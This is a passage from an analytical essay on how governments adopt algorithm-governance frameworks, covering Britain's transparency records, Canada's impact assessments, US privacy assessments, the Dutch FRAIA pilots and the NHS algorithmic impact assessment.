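Most of the data professionals who spoke to Fest and colleagues did not regularly use frameworks. Some of their comments sound like resistance. One police employee described experimenting first and asking prosecutors and lawyers afterwards whether the technique was permitted. Another thought the law and employees' professional integrity should be enough, and that anyone with a scientific education would go through the checklist before writing any code.

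But many officials made ethical choices that no framework recorded. The lead modeller at a tax agency told Veale and colleagues about an informal list of variables that the team left out of its models. The list included age and location, although the law allowed both. A modeller in a justice ministry left race out of a reoffending model, although a senior academic had suggested including it. One reason was that the model learned from convictions, and some racial groups might be more likely to be convicted. A data team in a small Dutch municipality was asked for a dashboard about one disadvantaged neighbourhood but built one for the whole municipality, because it feared that councillors would use the figures out of context.

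In *When the State Meets the Street*, Zacka argues that public policy depends on front-line officials acting as "sensible moral agents" who can interpret vague instructions and balance competing values. On this view, an auditor who finds no completed form may wrongly conclude that nobody thought about harm. Veale and colleagues had a related problem when looking for people to interview, because central agencies sometimes gave them registers of projects that poorly matched actual practice.

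The Dutch study offers the best evidence for choosing between these interpretations, because its researchers also attended meetings and spent time with staff. They found little hostility among data professionals, most of whom thought rules were important and some of whom wanted more legislation. Their complaint was that frameworks were too abstract to settle practical questions. One participant explained that when a lawyer says a project must follow a principle, the data scientist wants to know "do I need to go left or right?"

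Fest and colleagues combined existing ethical guidelines into a ten-point list to organise their findings, but they interpreted the points differently and found that many overlapped. They rewrote part of the article several times to make the list work. Since full-time researchers had this trouble with a framework they had designed themselves, it is not surprising that a municipal analyst struggles with one designed by someone else.

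Many officials probably accept a framework's aims but skip the document because they run out of time, can't translate its principles into a decision, or think they already do what it requires. Outright refusal seems less common, although people who reject AI ethics altogether are also less likely to volunteer for an interview about it. Those who do volunteer have reason to describe their own conduct favourably, which probably makes informal ethics look more common than it is. The UK study may be biased the other way, because its participants often described other people's bad habits.

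Informal ethics may also have little to do with any framework. Fest and colleagues think parts of frameworks enter professional practice implicitly, but they also credit public debate. Dutch officials had recently lived through a national scandal over childcare benefits. A data scientist who worries about bias may have learned to do so from the news or at university. None of these studies asked independent reviewers to look for problems in similar systems, some built by teams that used a framework and some by teams that relied on their own judgement. Such a comparison could show what the framework adds.

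Even good informal practice has drawbacks. People affected by a system can't challenge a decision they don't know anyone made, and professionals can only guard against harms they happen to notice. Informal practice also depends on who is in the job. If the tax agency's lead modeller leaves, a successor might find that adding location improves the predictions and not know why the team left it out. A short note recording the list and the reasons for it would prevent that, and would take far less time than most of the forms officials avoid.

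## What changed when frameworks became mandatory, and why agencies differed

Governments make frameworks compulsory partly so that good practice does not depend on individual officials. In the UK, though, announcing a requirement had almost no visible effect for ten months. Publication rose only at the end of 2024, by which time departments were also getting help from central staff and facing criticism in Parliament and the press. In Canada and the United States, agencies under the same rule have complied to very different degrees.

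### Britain's transparency records

The UK government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and announced on 6 February 2024 that every department would have to use it. ATRS records have two tiers, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*. One briefly describes what a tool does and why a public body uses it. The other covers the technical design, the data, the risks and how the body bought the tool.

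| Date | Records published | What had recently happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 7 | Government announces the requirement |
| Early December 2024 | 9 | Minister concedes that the public sector has neglected transparency |
| Mid-December 2024 | 23 | Government defines which tools count |
| End of January 2025 | 33 | Councils publish ten records voluntarily |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government simplifies the template |
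| July 2025 | Over 70 | Tailored support sessions begin |
| April 2026 | 125 | Departments' end-of-2025 deadline has passed |
| August 2026 | 136 | |

The 2024 figures come from *How is AI being used in UK government?* by the technology lawyer Tom Whittaker, who counted seven records at the time of the announcement, two more over the next ten months and 14 published together on 14 December. The 2025 totals come from the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and a parliamentary answer by Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*. The April 2026 figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The last row comes from *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, for which the research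 project Tesseract collected the records from the government's website and counted them.

Public bodies published about one record every four months while the scheme was voluntary, and about one every five months between the announcement and early December 2024. They then published 116 in roughly 16 months, or about seven a month. After April 2026, the rate fell to about three a month.

Some delay was inevitable because departments had to find their tools and clear the text for publication. But in March 2024 the government was already advertising a supported process that took about nine weeks, so a department that started at once could have published by June.

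Official figures are not always reliable. Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in November that public bodies had published "over 36" records, about half the number another minister had given in July. The figure probably came from an old answer. Organisations' reports about themselves may be even less reliable. In a National Audit Office survey described in Computer Weekly's *DSIT permanent secretary says more AI transparency needed*, eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the standard, but the whole register held seven records at the time. Some of the eight may have had nothing to register.

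### What else changed in 2024 and 2025

Central staff began offering help a month after the announcement. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* notice of March 2024 invited public bodies to join groups that would write their records side by side, and offered workshops and a team to answer questions and review drafts. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that an agreement in a meeting does not make teams send in records immediately. Her team therefore approached departments in phases and worked with their chief data officers to list the tools each one used.

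To make these lists, departments needed to know what counted. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools in pilot or full use that either significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public. Software that turns handwriting into text is outside the requirement when a department uses it on an archive, but inside it when used on application forms, because a misreading could affect someone's application. Until the government published this policy on 17 December 2024, a manager could reasonably have claimed not to know whether a tool counted. Its publication cannot have prompted the batch of 14 records, which came out three days earlier, though departments may have been working from a draft.

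Political pressure rose at about the same time. In November 2024 the Guardian reported on the missing records, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector had not taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, questioned the technology department about the small number of records. In its March report, the committee asked for an update within six months on departments' compliance and said it was "seriously concerned" about whether the technology department had enough leverage over the rest of the public sector.

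The requirement is government policy, not law, and the government enforces it mainly through funding. Murray (2026) explained in a parliamentary answer, *Government Departments*, that before a team receives funds for a tool covered by the standard, it must commit to publishing a record. This is probably effective, because most teams would rather fill in a template than lose their budget. But it does not cover tools that departments have already paid for, and it would probably miss free ones, as purchasing rules do in American cities. A team could also publish late after receiving the money.

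Departments were also using more AI. The audit office had found that 37% of 87 government bodies had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it, so the number of records would have risen even if the share of tools with a record had stayed the same. But growth in AI use alone is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold increase in 16 months.

Councils offer a rough comparison because they could join the same support groups but had no duty to publish. They contributed ten of the first 33 records, so help and encouragement can evidently produce some records without a mandate. But England alone has more than 300 councils, while the first phase of the compulsory rollout covered 17 departments, so councils published far fewer records per organisation. Those that took part were presumably the keenest.

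The mandate probably contributed to the rise, at least by giving central staff grounds to ask every department for a list of its tools. But the dates do not show how much of the rise came from the mandate and how much from the help, the criticism or the spending controls.

### How complete the register is

Departments met their end-of-2025 deadline by publishing records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by March 2025, according to the Government Digital Service. This leaves out any tool that a department had overlooked or started using after that date. It also leaves out arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that operate at some distance from ministers, even though many of them have to publish records. The scope policy's examples include the Land Registry and the prison and probation service.

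Murray told Parliament that departments do not have to report every AI tool to a central list, so nobody knows what share of the government's tools have a record. Tesseract found that the 136 records came from 73 bodies, none of which had more than six. Six seems low for the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits and pensions for millions of people, although many of its tools may be internal ones that it does not have to register. Bello y Villarino and colleagues noted in 2025, before the deadline, that many high-risk systems known to British civil society groups were still missing.

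Accuracy is another weakness. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a study of the British and Chinese registers, found that nobody reviews or verifies British records and that an organisation faces no formal consequences for leaving a tool out. A senior official in each organisation is accountable for whether its records are correct and up to date. Central staff do review some drafts, but they can make a description clearer without knowing whether it matches the tool.

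Even an accurate record may not affect a decision. A team doesn't have to publish one until its tool reaches the pilot stage, and by then it has usually chosen a design and often a supplier. Writing the record might make someone notice a missing safeguard, but nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. The British series is therefore good evidence that departments now produce records, but very weak evidence of uptake.

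The Government Digital Service set out to evaluate how well the records increase public understanding of government algorithms and trust in them. It lists the evaluation as complete in March 2026 but does not appear to have published the results. It says it analysed the published records, which could show whether they are easy to understand, but finding out whether they increase trust would require asking the public. In research for the original standard, members of the public liked having the information available but did not necessarily expect to look for it themselves. They wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it for them.

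### Canada's scored assessment

Canada made its framework compulsory from the start and required much more work. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, the directive took effect in April 2019. It covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about services to people outside government, such as employment insurance. The department responsible for each system must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score sets the system's impact level. That level helps determine which safeguards the department must add.

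The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. That makes 106 questions, up from 85 in an earlier version. A scored form gives a project team a more definite answer than a list of principles does, but Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported an early criticism that the score leaves room for interpretation. Departments score their own systems, so they may have the same incentive to aim for a low score that the Dutch auditors noticed.

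Compliance began slowly. Research Money cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board, the body that had issued the directive. By April 2024, five years after the directive took effect, the public register held 18 assessments, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. That is fewer than four a year, compared with about three records a year from British bodies when publication was voluntary. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian form is longer and covers a narrower set of systems, but it gives little support to the idea that a mandate is enough.

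Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, independently counted automated tools using news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests. She had found 303 by April 2024, and federal agencies used 95% of them, or about 288, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. The 18 assessments are equal to about 6% of those 288 tools.

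The true compliance rate is probably higher, because the directive does not cover most internal tools. The government published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the register's 409 systems from 42 institutions and found that 86% were for internal use. If the directive covered only the other 14%, about 57 systems, the 18 assessments would put compliance at just under a third.

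That estimate is not reliable either. The assessments and the register date from different years, and the register includes systems that departments were only exploring (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Internal use is also a poor guide to what the directive covers. An immigration officer who uses a tool to sort visa applications is a government employee, but the decision affects an applicant. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to check whether the directive covers each system.

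The new register would not be enough to show whether assessments change anything. Das and colleagues found that its entries cover technical capabilities and efficiency but include little about staff training, uncertainty or how much discretion officials keep. A reader could learn that a department uses a tool to sort cases, but not whether a caseworker may overrule it.

Departments also differ widely. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern systems at the immigration department. This may reflect the department's workload more than its diligence, since it makes many decisions about individual applicants. The forum also reports that IT departments often handled the early assessments, although technical staff may know little about law or human rights. It found that the immigration department's assessments improved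 when people from other disciplines took part.

### One American law, two departments

In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, Bamberger and Mulligan (2008) tried to explain why two departments responded so differently to the requirement to carry out privacy impact assessments. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires US federal agencies to complete one before they develop or buy a system that holds personal information. OMB guidance requires each assessment to identify the risks, discuss alternatives and state which choices the agency made as a result of the assessment. An agency that recorded those choices would produce direct evidence of uptake.

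The State Department planned to put radio-frequency chips, which a machine can read from a distance, in American passports, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to put them in the forms that foreign visitors carry, as part of a border programme called US-VISIT.

| | State | Homeland Security |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Seven paragraphs | More than 40 pages, in two assessments |
| Chip technology | Not mentioned | Data flows and access controls described |
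| Privacy risks | None identified | Set out in charts with countermeasures |
| Official responsible | Senior administrator with other duties | Chief privacy officer reporting to the secretary |
| Outside groups | No way to comment on the assessment | Meetings with privacy and immigration groups |

State officials discussed the danger of strangers secretly reading the chips as early as January 2003 but did not request tests until February 2005, several months after the department had completed its assessment. The department first proposed leaving the data unencrypted, arguing that anyone holding the passport could read the same details on the page. After public criticism, it added encryption, a locking code and shielding in the cover, and it launched the passport a year late. A serious assessment at the start might have prevented much of that delay.

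Homeland Security's chip would hold only an identifying number linked to a separate database. Outside groups and experts raised issues that influenced the later assessments and the design. The department abandoned the chips in 2007 because they could not reliably show which visitors had left the country. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy process contributed greatly to that decision. It may have, but tests had already found the chips unreliable, which would have been reason enough to stop.

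They attribute the difference mainly to Nuala O'Connor Kelly, Homeland Security's chief privacy officer. Congress had created the post by law, and it was the first of its kind in the federal government. Kelly belonged to the secretary's senior leadership team and kept both the department and the White House from editing the office's privacy assessments. Kelly could also put pressure on colleagues by pointing out that the office reported to Congress. At State, an assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with much else, and the post was vacant for over a year from 2005. The civil servants who did the daily privacy work had far less authority, though some had impressive experience.

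In Bamberger and Mulligan's account, expertise and timing also mattered. Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people who had managed privacy in business, and placed privacy officers in the department's operational divisions, including one for US-VISIT. A privacy officer inside a division can question a design while the engineers can still change it, whereas a central reviewer may see only the finished proposal.

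Their remaining explanation is that officials had to explain their projects to an outside advisory committee of privacy and security experts. This is less convincing for the assessments themselves, because both date from 2004 and the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005. The committee may have helped keep up the scrutiny afterwards.

### What two cases can prove

The same law produced both a serious assessment and a nearly empty one, so the legal duty alone cannot explain the better result. If anything, the duty was weaker at Homeland Security, because US-VISIT was for foreign visitors and OMB's guidance let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held information about foreigners.

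Two cases cannot show which differences between the departments mattered. Homeland Security was new, so Kelly had fewer settled habits to overcome. It had also faced outside pressure in December 2003, when Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had written the E-Government Act, publicly accused the department of breaking the law's privacy requirements over US-VISIT. The department published its first assessment of the programme the following year. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge interviews with Kelly and a former White House privacy adviser, but none with State's privacy staff, so they may have given Kelly too much credit. They describe their analysis as preliminary.

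Homeland Security's wider record also counts against the explanation that it was simply a well-run department. In figures that agencies reported for 2006, it lacked a complete and current privacy assessment for 76% of the systems that needed one, compared with 16% across government. Its share was the highest of any agency Bamberger and Mulligan mention. State reported having assessments for 151% of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently. By these figures, State would have ranked far ahead of Homeland Security.

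Kelly's influence may have reached only the most prominent programmes, or it may have faded. After Kelly resigned, the post was empty for ten months. Kelly's successor had little expertise in privacy policy, and a new secretary moved authority to a central policy office. The change of officer is a useful third comparison because the law and the department stayed the same. But the secretary also changed, and Bamberger and Mulligan did not compare the quality of assessments before and after.

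The problem continued after both officers had left. EPIC (2024), a privacy campaign group, told OMB that over the previous decade it had found many cases where Homeland Security, the FBI and other agencies had failed to complete required assessments. Campaigners look for failures, so this does not show how common they were. But GAO also found widespread gaps and made 62 recommendations to agencies about their privacy programmes.

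### Which parts of a duty seem to matter

In the Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), a group of campaigners, academics, lawyers and unions asked the British government to write the ATRS requirement into legislation. A law is harder for a new minister to drop, and courts can enforce it, but it does not guarantee compliance. American agencies still fail to complete some privacy assessments, which have been a legal duty for more than 20 years.

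A legal duty seems to work better when somebody enforces it against agencies. Congress roughly modelled privacy assessments on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which required agencies to write environmental impact statements. The act gave nobody the job of checking that agencies complied, and many resisted it. Then a presidential order strengthened a White House environmental council, which issued increasingly detailed instructions, and courts began halting projects when agencies had not complied. Bamberger and Mulligan recount that agency staff credit this oversight with making environmental concerns part of their work. Scholars still disagree about how well the act works. By contrast, nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court by 2008.

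Checking therefore probably does more than any other feature to prevent paper compliance. It matters less for getting a document published at all. Australia's unenforced policy produced AI statements from perhaps three-quarters of the bodies it covered, and British departments published dozens of records that nobody verified. Reviewers also have to read the contents, because someone who only counted assessments would have accepted State's seven paragraphs.

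There is reasonable evidence that help gets agencies started. Councils published records with help, though they had no duty to do so. Departments published almost nothing in the first ten months after the announcement, when many had help available but were under little pressure. This suggests that help works best for those who already want to take part, and that the rest also need pressure. Homeland Security's privacy officers offered a different kind of help, because they worked inside the projects and had a senior official's backing.

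A named owner matters if the owner can delay a project or appeal to someone who can. Both American departments had an official responsible for privacy, so an auditor checking only for a name would have found no difference between them. The British register has an owner for every record, but it is unclear how many owners would delay a launch because a record was wrong.

Agencies struggle without a clear scope, and one is easy to provide, but it did not make State take its assessment seriously. Deadlines probably speed up publication. Publication in Britain slowed after the end-of-2025 deadline, which fits that explanation, but departments may also have been running out of tools they knew about. A deadline that covers only "identified" tools also gives a department a reason to stop looking for others.

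The British rollout could still provide a better test of the mandate's effect. The government asked 17 large departments to start before the remaining departments and public bodies, and most records carry a publication date. A researcher could check whether each group published more records after the government asked it to start, or whether both groups increased together after the bad press of November 2024. The groups would not be perfectly comparable, because the government chose the largest departments to go first, but the comparison would be better evidence than the national total.

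## The Dutch fundamental rights assessment: from commission to use

No law has yet required Dutch public bodies to use the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), which Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry. But the ministry did pay experts to guide agencies through it. FRAIA's history therefore gives some idea of how much free help encourages agencies to use a voluntary framework.

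### Why the ministry ordered it, and what it covers

The university developed FRAIA in 2020 and 2021, while the Netherlands was dealing with the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Dialogic, a consultancy that later helped revise the tool, writes in *Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)* (2026) that an early, structured discussion helps stop agencies from rushing an algorithm into use without properly examining the consequences.

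The 2021 version has 57 questions in four parts, according to Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026), consultants who evaluated completed assessments for the ministry.

| Part | What the team has to work out | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | The problem, the aim, the public values at stake, the legal basis and who is responsible | 8 |
| 2. What? | Which data go in, how the algorithm works and where bias could arise | 23 |
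| 3. How? | How staff will use the output, how it will affect citizens and what the agency will tell them | 19 |
| 4. Fundamental rights | Which rights the algorithm affects, how seriously, and whether that is justified | 7 |

Part 4 is the most important, and the other three prepare for it. For the imaginary benefits agency's fraud model, a team would probably name the rights to privacy and equal treatment, find the laws that protect them, and judge how badly a false accusation would hurt a claimant. It would then consider whether the model finds fraud, whether a less intrusive method such as random checks would do as well, and whether the benefits justify the remaining harm. If the team finds the harm disproportionate, the agency has a reason to change or drop the model, but a favourable conclusion doesn't clear the model for use.

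FRAIA is intended for discussion by a mixed group and includes a table of suggested roles for each part. Many organisations thought everyone listed had to attend, and some wondered what a human resources officer or a citizens' panel would add. Facilitators told unsure organisations to invite whoever could answer the questions. The groups were usually still mixed, because no single profession knows the law, the data and the daily work.

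### Free places that were hard to fill

Two years after publication, few agencies knew about the tool. In Government.nl's interview *FRAIA in Action*, the Utrecht data ethicist Julia Straatman recalled that it had "remained relatively unknown" and that the ministry wanted it introduced more widely, especially to municipalities. In 2023 the ministry therefore commissioned pilots from the university and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of government technology specialists.

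*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers at first invited only municipalities to join the pilots. Too few applied, so they invited other government bodies, and even then they struggled to fill the places. They ended up with 15 projects. Eight came from seven of the country's roughly 340 municipalities. Most of the rest came from bodies such as the tax administration, the military police and two provinces. One was with the Open State Foundation, a non-profit, and was still unfinished when the report came out.

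The organisers thought that many bodies didn't know about FRAIA, felt that assessing algorithms had little to do with them, or had no suitable algorithm to assess. Where there was a suitable algorithm, colleagues sometimes would not support reviewing it. Several organisations were keen but too short-staffed to find time before 2024.

These are the organisers' impressions, and they did not publish how many bodies they approached or how many gave each reason. The low take-up is still informative, because most places were hard to fill even though the offer removed one common obstacle, the fear of lacking the expertise to use the tool. The offer could not give an agency more staff time or make a manager care about the result.

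### Fifteen projects, five hours each

A standard project took five hours, usually spread over three days, plus half an hour each for an introductory call and an evaluation. Utrecht's schedule allowed four hours for the 50 questions in Parts 1 to 3, just under five minutes each, and one hour for Part 4. The guild's standard schedule allowed only two hours for the 42 questions in Parts 2 and 3, less than three minutes each. Both teams changed their schedules when a case needed it.

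Five hours was enough in many projects, and some groups finished early. Others ran out of time, particularly when people disagreed about a choice or had not yet made it. The guild's staff found that groups often discussed data quality or performance only in the abstract, because examining the algorithm itself would have taken too long. In its intake form, the guild warned applicants that the pilot would not produce a full, in-depth FRAIA, but it also listed a completed FRAIA among the intended results.

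Groups ranged from three to 20 people, so the sessions alone could take 15 to 100 hours of staff time. In the larger groups, a few people did most of the talking, and one participant had been told to attend without understanding why. Some smaller groups included only the people needed to answer the questions, which left nobody to challenge the answers. Straatman and colleagues recommend four to eight people, or 20 to 40 hours. Outside developers were useful because they could explain how the algorithm worked, but several warned that they would have to charge their clients for the time.

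Before the sessions started, some organisations could not tell whether a technology counted as an algorithm or affected a fundamental right. Several believed that FRAIA applied only to AI systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, although it also covers simple programs that follow fixed rules.

Some organisations had not decided what the finished document was for, who was ordering the assessment, who would receive it, who would keep it up to date, or whether anyone would use it to decide if the project should continue. Nearly all of them had also chosen to assess an algorithm they had already built or were using, which made the technical questions easier to answer but left less room to change anything.

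A few projects seem to have come close to uptake. In some, the group's discussion exposed ethical problems serious enough to take the case back to the people responsible for it, even though no fundamental right was at stake. One participant said FRAIA had revealed problems that the organisation needed to act on, including some beyond the project. But Straatman and colleagues do not report how many projects this happened in, or whether anyone then altered or stopped an algorithm.

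### What participants needed to carry on

All the participating organisations wanted a pre-scan, a few quick questions to show whether an algorithm needs the full assessment. Even those who valued FRAIA thought they could not complete it for every algorithm that might be high-risk. Rotterdam already uses a pre-scan for each of its algorithms. If the city then does a FRAIA, someone must sign off on the results and is accountable for them. Straatman told Government.nl that most other organisations lack such a process and that FRAIA often remains a "one-off exercise".

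A pre-scan would save a lot of work, but the agency would be screening its own algorithms and might be tempted to rate them as low risk. One participant proposed doing Part 4 first and stopping if it identified no affected right. Straatman and colleagues disagreed, because the parts depend on one another. They have a point, since a team that hasn't looked at the data can't easily tell whether an algorithm discriminates. But if agencies have to complete the full assessment to find out reliably whether they need it, busy ones will probably guess instead.

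Participants also wanted a link to the data protection assessment that European privacy law requires for some uses of personal data. The vast majority of organisations found doing both redundant because the questions often overlapped. One suggested adding a few FRAIA questions to the quick privacy scan that staff already completed.

Many organisations still wanted a trained moderator. They needed help interpreting the questions, judging when an answer was good enough, and deciding how seriously an algorithm affected a right. Some planned to train their own staff, and Utrecht offers a course for this. A small municipality may have too few high-risk algorithms to justify training someone, so Straatman and colleagues proposed a pool of moderators for the whole government. They also suggested that municipalities with the same algorithm might share all or part of an assessment.

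### How far to trust the good reviews

Sceptical participants were "always positively surprised", according to both the report and the interview. But in some organisations, according to a footnote in the report, only the person who had arranged the pilot was enthusiastic. Perhaps the others disliked the process but still found it better than they had expected, though "always" is a strong claim given the footnote.

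Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were already motivated and that organisations choosing their own cases were less likely to bring a very risky or controversial algorithm. The five hours might have gone much worse for an agency defending a fraud model in court.

There was also no comparison group. Participants especially liked hearing how colleagues from other professions saw the algorithm, and a well-run meeting without FRAIA's questions might have given them much of that. To find out what the questions add, researchers would have to give similar teams the same moderator and five hours, with and without the document, and compare how many problems each group found.

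The people judging the tool also had a stake in it. Iris Muis helped write FRAIA, and she and Straatman work at the university unit that ran half the pilots. The facilitators evaluated the sessions with the people they had just helped, sometimes straight after the last session, which may have made participants more polite. Utrecht's facilitators did not normally have access to the finished documents, so they could not later check the quality of the answers. However, they reported their recruitment problems and many complaints in detail, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to advertise the tool.

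*Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (Muis, Straatman and Kamphorst, 2025), a peer-reviewed article, draws on the same 15 projects. It makes recommendations for practitioners and calls for an informal FRAIA community where they could share advice. The ministry had paid for the projects, but the article received no funding. Peer review may have improved the reasoning, but the article is not a second test of the tool because it draws on the same volunteers and facilitators.

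### Ten completed assessments, marked by outsiders

Blijden and colleagues did not help write FRAIA, and they could read assessments that agencies had completed. The ministry invited dozens of organisations to send the researchers their completed assessments. Five responded, sending ten in total. The others may have been reluctant to share their answers, or may have had nothing to send.

The consultants judged whether each of the 570 answers addressed the question and included reasons. They could not check whether the answers were true.

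| Part | Complete | Adequate but thin | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why? | 54% | 14% | 27% |
| 2. What? | 37% | 18% | 39% |
| 3. How? | 57% | 19% | 18% |
| 4. Fundamental rights | 46% | 11% | 35% |

The remaining answers received no mark, mostly because the PDF's text boxes had cut them off. Weighted by the number of questions in each part, about 30% of all answers were incomplete. Four of the ten assessments were high quality, while the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. The consultants marked generously in one respect, giving credit for information that an agency had put in its privacy assessment instead.

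Some of the gaps were basic. In three of the ten, the consultants could not work out what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, which made it hard to judge whether the algorithm was necessary. Four did not adequately explain the legal basis. Several teams, asked how open they could be about the algorithm, answered "very open". When teams had to describe effects on citizens, they often wrote about effects on their own organisation.

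The six privacy assessments that came with the FRAIAs were all reasonable to excellent. Since the same organisations could fill in a long form well, a general shortage of time probably does not fully explain the weak answers in the FRAIAs. Staff knew data protection law better and could consult guidance from the privacy regulators. Most of the organisations had no human rights lawyer, and only one could afford to hire a specialist. The legal duty to carry out some privacy assessments may also have made staff more careful. Five organisations are too few to separate these explanations.

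The marks also give some reason to doubt that using moderators improves the answers. Four of the five organisations had one, but the consultants found no consistent link between moderation and the quality of the answers. The moderators mostly kept the discussion on track, and an agency that cannot judge whether an algorithm violates a right probably needs a lawyer's help more than better moderation.

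Blijden and colleagues warn that a poor document may follow a good discussion. This would be the reverse of paper compliance, since the agency would have done some of the work but have little on paper to prove it. All five organisations said FRAIA had started ethical conversations that they had rarely or never had before. The consultants did not attend the sessions, so they relied on the organisations' accounts.

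It is less clear that the conversations changed any decisions. Most of the organisations had no fixed rule for when to start a FRAIA, and some did not know how to use its results in their decisions. The consultants' list of interview questions included whether an organisation had ever carried out a FRAIA and concluded that it could not use the algorithm, but their report mentions no such case. Such cases may still have occurred, but a reported one would have been the best available evidence of uptake.

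### The 2026 revision

The government announced a new version of the assessment, known by its Dutch abbreviation IAMA, on 17 February 2026. *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (Digital Government, 2026) describes it as simpler and more closely aligned with the AI Act, with the questions that relate to the Act marked. Agencies can still use it for algorithms that are not AI, according to *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026).

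The old document was 95 pages long, and about three-quarters of it was explanation. The new version puts the explanation in a separate guide, the *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026). This should make the form less daunting, although a team that doesn't understand "proportionality" will still have to read the guide.

Three of the five people who wrote the new version also wrote the first one, and Straatman has joined them. They know the pilot participants' complaints firsthand, but the revision would benefit from an evaluation by someone else. The consultants' marks apply only to the old version. The announcement does not mention a pre-scan or a pool of moderators, which participants and organisers had suggested two years earlier. The ministry planned to ask organisations over the following months how it could best support the rollout.

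### A European duty, now due in December 2027

In 2022 the lower house of the Dutch parliament passed a motion to make assessments compulsory before agencies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A second motion in 2023 covered all high-risk algorithms in central government. The cabinet replied that all new high-risk systems must undergo a human rights assessment, but it let agencies use a tool other than FRAIA.

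According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the AI Act will require public bodies and private providers of public services to complete such an assessment before they deploy most of the kinds of AI it lists as high-risk. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

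This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July. According to the regulation, late technical standards and late national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. The duty will now apply to these systems from 2 December 2027 (amended *Article 113*; *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS). As of early December 2026, it is law but will not apply for another year.

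The same regulation deals with the overlap that annoyed the Dutch participants. Under the amended Article 27, an agency may refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them into its fundamental rights assessment. The EU's AI Office must also provide a template questionnaire, which it was still developing in February 2026. The Dutch government expects the revised FRAIA to help agencies meet the duty, but agencies may have to transfer their answers to the EU questionnaire.

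An agency will also have to send its results to the national authority that supervises the market for AI, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*. Every assessment will then have at least one outside recipient, which many of the pilot documents lacked. Any improvement in the answers will probably depend on the authority having enough staff to read them and sending back the bad ones.

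Even a well-enforced duty would miss many of the algorithms for which the Dutch government recommends FRAIA. The Act covers only high-risk AI, but FRAIA is also for "impactful" algorithms, which may not be AI. The Dutch tax administration reported impactful algorithms but no high-risk AI in 2025, so it might not have to carry out any assessments.

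## Other cases: health data, city algorithms, an assurance pilot and data governance

FRAIA was used on real algorithms partly because the Dutch ministry paid people to apply it. At about the same time, England's health service wanted to make an impact assessment a condition of access to valuable data. But the assessment depended on a national database that does not appear to have opened.

### An assessment without its platform

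The NHS AI Lab, which promoted AI in England's health service, commissioned an algorithmic impact assessment from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies the social effects of data and AI. The lab was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform, a large collection of scans that researchers and companies could use to build and test AI. Under the institute's *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), it would design the assessment, check with a range of stakeholders that it was feasible, and publish the steps needed for a trial "if the NHS AI Lab were to set up" the platform.

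The institute reviewed the literature, interviewed twenty stakeholders and developed the process in several rounds, according to techUK's *Event round-up*, a trade association's account of a talk by the researchers. They had few examples to copy, because they knew of only one place, Canada, where anyone had used such assessments in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out the process for teams that want the scans. It has seven stages:

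1. The team writes down the harms and benefits its project might bring.
2. A data access committee filters the applications.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project with the team.
4. The team adds what it learned to its assessment.
5. The committee decides whether to release the data.
6. The platform publishes the assessment.
7. The team revises the assessment as the project changes.

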